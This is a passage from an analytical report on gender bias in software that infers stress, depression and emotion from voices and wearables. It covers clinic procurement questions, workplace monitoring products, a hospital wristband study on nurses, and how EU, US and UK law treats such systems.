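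Software can also make a different kind of error by describing a physical complaint as an emotional one. In an experiment described by Cho, Rickman took 617 real long-term care records, changed only the words that gave the patient's gender, and had language models summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described cognitive decline and fracture risk objectively for men, but softened the same facts into emotional sensitivity and anxiety for women. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such gap. Harm to patients is plausible, since a doctor who relied on a biased summary might overlook a fracture risk, but the experiment did not test for it. The experiment also tested software that writes summaries, not detectors that use body signals.

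The evidence is weakest for Cho's claim that a detector could mistake the normal fall in heart rate variability after ovulation for a sign of anxiety. This is physiologically plausible, but the article presents it in a table of illustrative examples and cites no test in which a detector raised more false alerts in that phase of the menstrual cycle. In another example from the table, a woman's phone rarely leaves a small area because she is caring for children, and software could mistake this for the withdrawal that accompanies depression. Comparing her with her own baseline would help only if she was already caring for the children when the software recorded that baseline.

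### What patients think

Mazur and colleagues left it to later studies to determine whether patients would accept the tool. Their own sample can't show this, because all the participants had volunteered to record themselves for money, and many people who would object had presumably never signed up.

The closest evidence on how women and men feel about automated assessment concerns digital treatment. In a German study that Cho cites, women choosing between hypothetical mental health services gave more weight to whether the provider was human, while men gave more weight to cost and waiting time. In a large trial of a digital insomnia programme, women and men dropped out at almost the same rate, but men tended to find the programme ineffective or too slow, while women tended to run out of time or miss human contact. These findings suggest that women may be less comfortable with an automated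 assessment, but they may not apply to a one-minute recording followed by a conversation with a doctor, which is very different from weeks of treatment by app.

Some companies have guessed at patients' objections. Limbic, which makes a text-based screening tool, considered analysing speech but decided against it. Axios' *New AI tools are helping doctors screen for mental health conditions* (2023) attributes the decision to the inconvenience of enabling a microphone and concern about recording people's sensitive thoughts. Kintsugi's slides, by contrast, describe software that runs in the background of a medical call and is "invisible to the patient".

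A patient who doesn't know about the analysis can't refuse or correct it, and finding out later could damage their trust. The review *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* lists emotional profiling among the risks of collecting such data, because a record of someone's emotions could lead to discrimination. People with a history of mental illness have particular reason to worry about this. Clinics should therefore tell patients about the analysis before recording starts and offer the questionnaire as an alternative.

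### What a clinic should ask before using a detector

Cho offers developers a seven-step checklist, which includes reporting accuracy by gender and checking it again after release. One of the checklist's tests is too lenient for a clinic. Cho defines a "disparate-impact ratio" as one group's performance divided by the other's, and the test accepts any ratio between 0.8 and 1.2. Kintsugi's software would just pass, because its sensitivity for men is 0.80 times that for women, and its specificity for women is 0.82 times that for men. Yet the share of depressed men it misses is 1.6 times the share of depressed women it misses.

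Cho's own example shows how easily the measure causes confusion. The phone study's ratio is given as 0.68, outside the accepted range, but dividing the two accuracies gives 0.82, which is inside it. The lower figure must compare something else, perhaps how often the software flagged each group. A clinic should ask for the actual error rates and put these questions to the seller:

- What are the sensitivity and specificity for women and for men, and how many people with the illness did each test include? For Kintsugi's tool, the answer is in the published article.
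- How many women and men get no definite result? A developer can raise both accuracy figures by leaving more people in the uncertain group.
- What did the developer compare the results with? Agreement with a questionnaire can't show that a tool is better than the questionnaire, and a clinic that already gives every patient the PHQ-9 has little to gain from software trained to predict it.
- Did the test include patients like ours? People who answer an advertisement on social media may speak differently from patients describing symptoms to a doctor, and a phone line may change the sound of the voice.
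- Does the evidence cover trans and non-binary patients? In Kintsugi's test group, 0.7% gave their gender as "other", about 31 people, and the article reports no separate results for them.
- Which version of the model is in the product, and has a regulator authorised it for this use? Authorisation wouldn't settle the question of gender, because, according to Cho, regulators clear digital treatments without requiring separate results for women and men.
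- Who sets the thresholds, and can the clinic change them? If men and women need different ones, the clinic also needs a rule for patients who don't state a gender.
- What will staff do after each of the possible results? A negative result should never replace a question about mood when a patient seems unwell.

The answers may still not apply to the clinic's own patients. The clinic can check by running a trial in which every patient also completes the questionnaire and the software's result doesn't influence care. Detecting a gap as large as Kintsugi's with 80% power takes about 160 depressed patients of each gender with a definite result. If 20% of patients are depressed and 20% of results are uncertain, the clinic would need to test about 1,000 women and 1,000 men. A small practice can't do this alone, but several practices using the same software version and thresholds could combine their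 results.

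## Use at work and what the law allows

At work, a detector's result can go to a manager who decides on pay, shifts and promotion, whereas in a clinic it goes to someone whose job is to help the patient. Employees may not know that a detector is running because, as the journalist Whizy Kim points out, few rules require employers to tell them.

### Products, trials and patents

News reports about mood monitoring often mix existing products with ideas. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (21 August 2026) mainly discusses patents and notes that companies never commercialise most of them. The Decoder's *Pseudoscientific emotion AI is invading the workplace, an Atlantic report shows* covers more software that employers already use or are trying out. Fortune (2024) describes a trial by the office furniture maker Framery. The Future of Privacy Forum's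 *Red Lines under EU AI Act* discusses a Hungarian bank that analysed emotions in recorded voices.

| Company | What the system analyses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MetLife | Pitch and tone of call centre agents | In use |
| Budapest Bank | Emotions in the voices of employees and customers | Used until the data protection authority intervened in 2022 |
| Imentiv AI | Faces and voices of job candidates | On sale |
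| Burger King | Friendliness of staff, through a headset chatbot | Pilot |
| Framery | Heart rate and breathing of people in an office booth | Tested |
| WeWork | Facial expressions in co-working spaces | Prototype, never rolled out |
| Microsoft | Body language and expressions in meetings | Patent filing |
| Amazon, Nvidia | Emotions in voice or audio | Patent filings |
| Meta | The wearer's emotions, from voice and surroundings | Patent |

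WeWork's prototype gave a high happiness score to anyone with an uncomfortable smile. Neither The Irish Times nor The Decoder reports error rates by gender for the products on sale or in use.

Nearly two thirds of large US companies monitor employees in some way, according to a Gartner figure in The Irish Times. The figure includes tracking of locations, keystrokes and messages, so it doesn't measure how many companies use emotion detectors.

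Hospital staff, police officers and soldiers have worn stress-sensing devices for research, but this doesn't show that their employers use them routinely. Systems for drivers and pilots usually monitor fatigue rather than stress. The pilot trainee model described earlier used questionnaires, so it isn't evidence of how well such systems work for women.

### A wristband detector tested on nurses

In *When Wellness Stress Detection Enters Healthcare Workflows*, Kwon, Yoon and colleagues (2026) tested whether wristband stress detectors still work in a hospital. They used three public datasets recorded with the same model of wristband: WESAD; Stress-Predict, in which 35 people did a colour-naming task and a milder version of the Trier interview; and recordings of 15 nurses during their shifts. They trained detectors on two datasets and tested them on the third. They also tested a simple score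 that needs no training, the number of skin conductance peaks in about a minute.

| Test dataset | AUROC, counting peaks | AUROC, logistic regression | AUROC, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| WESAD | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Stress-Predict | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Nurses | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

Logistic regression uses a weighted sum of features, while gradient boosting combines many small decision trees. With the nurses as the target, the 95% interval for logistic regression runs from 0.42 to 0.66, which includes 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Among the thirteen nurses who had both stressful and calm periods, the median AUROC per nurse was 0.51.

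Four methods that adapt a detector to new data hardly helped, leaving the AUROC for nurses between 0.54 and 0.57. Adding labelled data from eight of the nurses to the training set raised the AUROC for the others by only about 0.03.

### Did the detector fail because the nurses were women?

WESAD's participants are mostly men. The nurse dataset, described by Hosseini, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2022), in *A multimodal sensor dataset for continuous stress detection of nurses*, has 15 women and no men. It would be easy to conclude that wristbands detect stress in men and miss it in women, but much else differs between the two datasets:

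| | WESAD | Nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 27.5 on average | 30 to 55 |
| Source of stress | Trier Social Stress Test | Hospital work during the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Movement | Mostly sitting or standing | Normal work, including walking and patient care |
| Wrist | Non-dominant | Dominant |
| Source of the labels | The task | Nurses' answers after the shift |
| Share of windows labelled as stress | 25% | 80% |

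The labels are a particular problem. An algorithm trained on recordings of drivers picked out periods that looked stressful, and the nurses confirmed or rejected them at the end of the shift. If there were several periods, the nurses labelled at most the six longest. They could also report stress that the algorithm had missed, but Kwon and colleagues note that nobody did. Most of the "calm" windows therefore probably come from periods that the algorithm had mistaken for stress. Telling these false alarms from real stress is much harder than telling a job interview from reading a magazine.

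Movement alone could account for much of the drop. Within WESAD, the logistic regression's AUROC fell to 0.47 in the 102 windows with the most movement. This subset is small, but it comes from the same mostly male group in which the detector otherwise worked well.

A lack of women in the training data can't explain the whole pattern either. Counting skin conductance peaks involves no training, yet its AUROC was also far lower for the nurses. The logistic regression that did well on WESAD was trained on data from the female nurses and the Stress-Predict volunteers, who included both women and men (Iqbal, Simpkin and colleagues, 2022, *Stress Monitoring Using Wearable Sensors*). Detection was just as poor for these volunteers as for the nurses, even though the interview significantly changed the heart rate of 27 of the 35.

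None of this rules out a sex difference. Women's skin conductance could respond less to stress, for example, and Kwon and colleagues did not compare the sexes. A fair test would record female and male nurses on the same wards, using the same wristband and labelling method. Researchers could also compare women and men within Stress-Predict if its files identify their sex, but with only 35 people they could detect only a very large gap.

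### From a wrong score to a harm

At a threshold of 0.5, the logistic regression flagged 58% of the nurses' stressful windows and 54% of the calm ones. An eight-hour shift contains 450 windows of 64 seconds. If 45 of them were stressful, the detector would catch 26 and raise 217 false alarms. A nurse could ignore the watch's alerts, but a manager who saw only the total number might think the nurse was struggling.

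Kwon and colleagues predict several ways this could go wrong in a hospital:

- The detector could mistake lifting a patient or hurrying to a call for stress.
- It could miss distress during a conversation with a dying patient's family.
- Averages for a whole ward could look more reliable than the scores behind them.
- A hospital might introduce the scores for staff wellbeing and later use them to judge performance.

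A gender gap in the detector's error rates would bias the ward averages, and collecting more data wouldn't fix that. Suppose 20% of everyone's working time is stressful, and a detector catches 80% of it in both women and men but raises false alarms in 30% of women's calm time and 20% of men's. It would flag stress in 39% of working time on a ward where 90% of the staff are women, and in 34% on a ward where 30% are. The first ward would appear more stressed although both are under equal strain. The hospital might then give it extra staff that the other ward needs just as much, or blame its manager for a problem that doesn't exist.

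A detector that misses stress harms workers when its score decides who gets help. If a company offers breaks only after an alert, and the detector catches 80% of men's stress but 65% of women's, women will get a smaller share of the breaks they need than men. In hiring, bias could harm men instead. People label men as angry more often than women who make the same facial movements, so software that has learned this bias could reject more men for seeming hostile.

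In *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, Boyd and Andalibi (2023) studied patent applications and warned that this technology's failures can influence important decisions and worsen inequality without being noticed. Someone who doesn't get an interview because of a wrong emotion score is unlikely to learn why.

These are predictions. The documented cases are less specific:

- Budapest Bank's analysis of voices broke data protection law, according to the Hungarian authority. The Future of Privacy Forum's account gives no error rates and doesn't mention a gender gap.
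- UnitedHealth marked down social workers for keyboard inactivity while they were talking to patients, according to a New York Times investigation that The Decoder cites. The company was measuring activity, not emotion, but the case shows how a crude score can penalise people for doing their job.
- The American Civil Liberties Union alleges that the screening company HireVue and its client Intuit denied a deaf employee a promotion. The rejection email advised her to "practice active listening". Both companies dispute the claims, which concern disability.

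None of these cases shows that a worker was harmed because a stress or emotion detector was less accurate for one gender. Such harm would be hard to document because doing so requires both error rates by gender and a record of what managers did with the scores.

### How workers respond

Workers have objected to monitoring in general. Meta says it scaled back a plan to record mouse movements and keystrokes after staff complained. Jeffrey Stanton, who studies workplace monitoring at Syracuse University, told The Irish Times that employers face less resistance if they involve workers in the decision. He thinks cameras that track expressions could be useful as long as nobody uses them for negative feedback.

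Dunham (2026), in *AI is learning to detect bullying bosses. Should you trust it?*, interviewed Robert Hurley, who studies trust in organisations, about software that scans staff messages for harassment. Hurley expects employees who trust their employer to believe the monitoring is for their benefit, and those who don't to see it as an invasion of privacy.

Twenty-one nurses joined the wristband study without payment, seven in each of three phases, and six did not complete it. The paper doesn't give their reasons. Those who stayed had volunteered and could switch the device off, so we can learn little from their cooperation about how employees would respond if they found it hard to refuse.

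These accounts don't separate women's views from men's or report those of gender minorities, and opposition to keystroke logging doesn't measure opinion about stress detection. Trans and non-binary workers have another reason for concern, because a detector with separate thresholds for women and men would require them to state a gender to their employer. An employer that wants to know what its staff think should survey them anonymously before buying a system, and report results for small groups only if nobody could identify the people in them.

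### The European Union's ban

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*).

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain how it reads the ban. It covers inferences from biometric data, which in the Commission's view include heartbeats, brain signals, voices, faces and typing patterns. "Workplace" includes home offices and vehicles, and the ban protects job applicants, contractors and volunteers as well as employees. The Commission gives these examples, among others:

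| Use | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by voice | Banned |
| A call centre tracks its customers' anger by voice | Not covered by the ban |
| Staff use emotion recognition for their own training | Allowed if HR doesn't see the results and they have no effect on the job |
| Emotion recognition in recruitment or during probation | Banned |
| General monitoring of stress levels | Banned |
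| Detection of burnout or depression in employees | Banned |
| Stress monitoring of someone using dangerous machines or chemicals | Allowed if high stress poses a specific danger |
| Fatigue warnings for pilots and drivers | Not emotion recognition |
| Counting how often a news presenter smiles | Not emotion recognition |
| Inferring emotions from written text alone | Not covered by the ban |

The guidelines therefore rule out an ordinary workplace wellness programme in which the employer monitors stress with wristbands, even with good intentions. The medical exception doesn't apply, because the Commission limits therapeutic use to certified medical devices and excludes monitoring of general wellbeing.

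Employers that rely on the safety exception must show an explicit need and check whether a less intrusive method would work. The danger must be to life or health, so preventing theft is not enough. Employers may not reuse the data to assess performance.

The Act treats fatigue differently because it classes fatigue as a physical state, like pain. This distinction is hard to apply to a device that measures the heart and skin, because a raised pulse is also a physical state and a company could argue that its wristband detects only arousal. The guidelines count against this argument, since they specifically reject measuring employees' anxiety from their stress levels. But they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

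The Future of Privacy Forum also notes that it is unclear, for example, whether the ban covers mood or a meeting transcription tool that can also infer emotions. The ban probably does not cover an employee's own watch if the employer is not involved in its use. Similarly, the guidelines allow people to use a language-learning app with emotion recognition privately, but do not allow a school to require it.

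Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other duties, examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, which would include a shortage of women. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emotion recognition, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery. The ban on inferring emotions at work remains in force.

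Other EU rules apply alongside the Act. In the Budapest Bank case, the Hungarian authority relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It stressed that employees are vulnerable because they are subordinate to their employer. Member states can also pass stricter laws to protect workers. A separate directive forbids the use of automated systems to process data on the emotional or psychological state of people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. Member states had until December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

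### The United States and the United Kingdom

The US has no equivalent ban, but some states regulate parts of the process. According to Dunham, Illinois restricts the use of voiceprints and facial geometry, and Maine requires employers to tell workers about surveillance tools. The Illinois law covers only the identifiers it lists, which don't include heart rate or skin conductance, so it offers little protection against a stress wristband. The federal Americans with Disabilities Act limits medical examinations of employees. How it applies to a wristband would depend on whether using the device counts as a medical examination and whether wearing it is voluntary.

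Discrimination law applies to what the employer does with a score. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids sex discrimination in employment, including neutral practices that put one sex at a disadvantage, unless the employer can show they are job-related and necessary for the business. In 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give cases about such neutral practices low priority, but the order did not repeal the statute, and workers can still sue.

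The 80% rule would miss some unequal treatment in hiring. If software wrongly rejected 10% of suitable women and 20% of suitable men as hostile, the men's selection rate would be 0.89 times the women's, which is above the rule's 0.8 threshold.

In the US, Title VII forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for women and men on employment tests when they select people for jobs or promotion. Correcting gender bias with separate thresholds could therefore be illegal in hiring. Comparing each person with their own baseline doesn't have this problem, but an employer has no earlier recordings of an applicant.

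The UK relies on general law. Under the Equality Act 2010, a practice that puts one sex at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless the employer can justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Gender reassignment is also a protected characteristic. Separate thresholds for women and men could be direct sex discrimination, which employers generally can't justify this way.

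UK data protection law gives health data extra protection, and stress or depression scores could count as health data. Employers need a lawful basis for collecting such data, and consent is a weak one when staff can't freely refuse. People can also contest significant automated decisions made without meaningful human involvement, though this only helps those who know that a detector was used.

Neither country's discrimination law requires developers to publish error rates by gender before selling a detector. Christopher To, who teaches human resource management at Rutgers, advises employers to ask sellers for false positive and false negative rates, ideally checked by an outsider, and for performance across protected groups. An employer that doesn't ask may not learn of a performance gap between groups until it is sued.

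### Would equal accuracy answer the objections?

The case for a ban starts with poor reliability. The AI Act's preamble lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as shortcomings of emotion recognition. Making a detector equally accurate for women and men wouldn't resolve this objection, because it could still be unreliable for both. The nurse test supports the objection for wristbands, but its labels are too weak for the result to be conclusive.

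The preamble also warns of discrimination. Equal error rates for women and men would largely address the concern about gender discrimination, provided the labels are sound and the test covers the actual job. The detector could still work worse for other groups, such as older or disabled workers.

The imbalance of power between employer and employee would remain even if the detectors were accurate. A worker who fears losing a promotion can't freely refuse a wristband. Greater accuracy also makes the loss of privacy worse, because the detector reveals more. Ellen Cushing, who wrote the Atlantic article, worries that if the software works, employees will have the extra work of "making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". Monitoring may itself cause stress, a risk the European Commission mentions for wearables.

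A ban can also push companies elsewhere. MorphCast, which analyses facial expressions in meetings, moved its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area after the EU's ban. It still can't sell its product for banned uses in the EU, but the ban doesn't protect workers in other countries.

Those who favour regulated safety uses can point to situations where a missed warning could kill someone. A driver who falls asleep endangers other people too, and a warning in the cab needn't go to the employer. Equal accuracy for women and men is essential in such uses. If a fatigue alarm caught 90% of dangerous episodes in men and 75% in women, it would miss two and a half times as many episodes in women for the same amount of fatigue. If the company lengthened shifts because it trusted the alarm, women could be less safe than before.

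Even if the alarm were equally accurate for women and men, it would be justified only if it also caught most dangerous episodes, raised few enough false alarms that drivers didn't ignore it, and provided a benefit beyond that of shorter shifts and proper breaks.

The argument for general stress monitoring is weaker because employers can find out whether people are overworked in other ways, such as checking overtime and staffing levels or running an anonymous survey. A survey can also have gender bias if men admit to less stress, but it lets people choose what to reveal. The EU's policy of banning general stress monitoring but allowing narrow safety uses fits the current evidence better than a total ban or unrestricted use. It would fit better still if the duty to check for bias already applied to the uses it allows.
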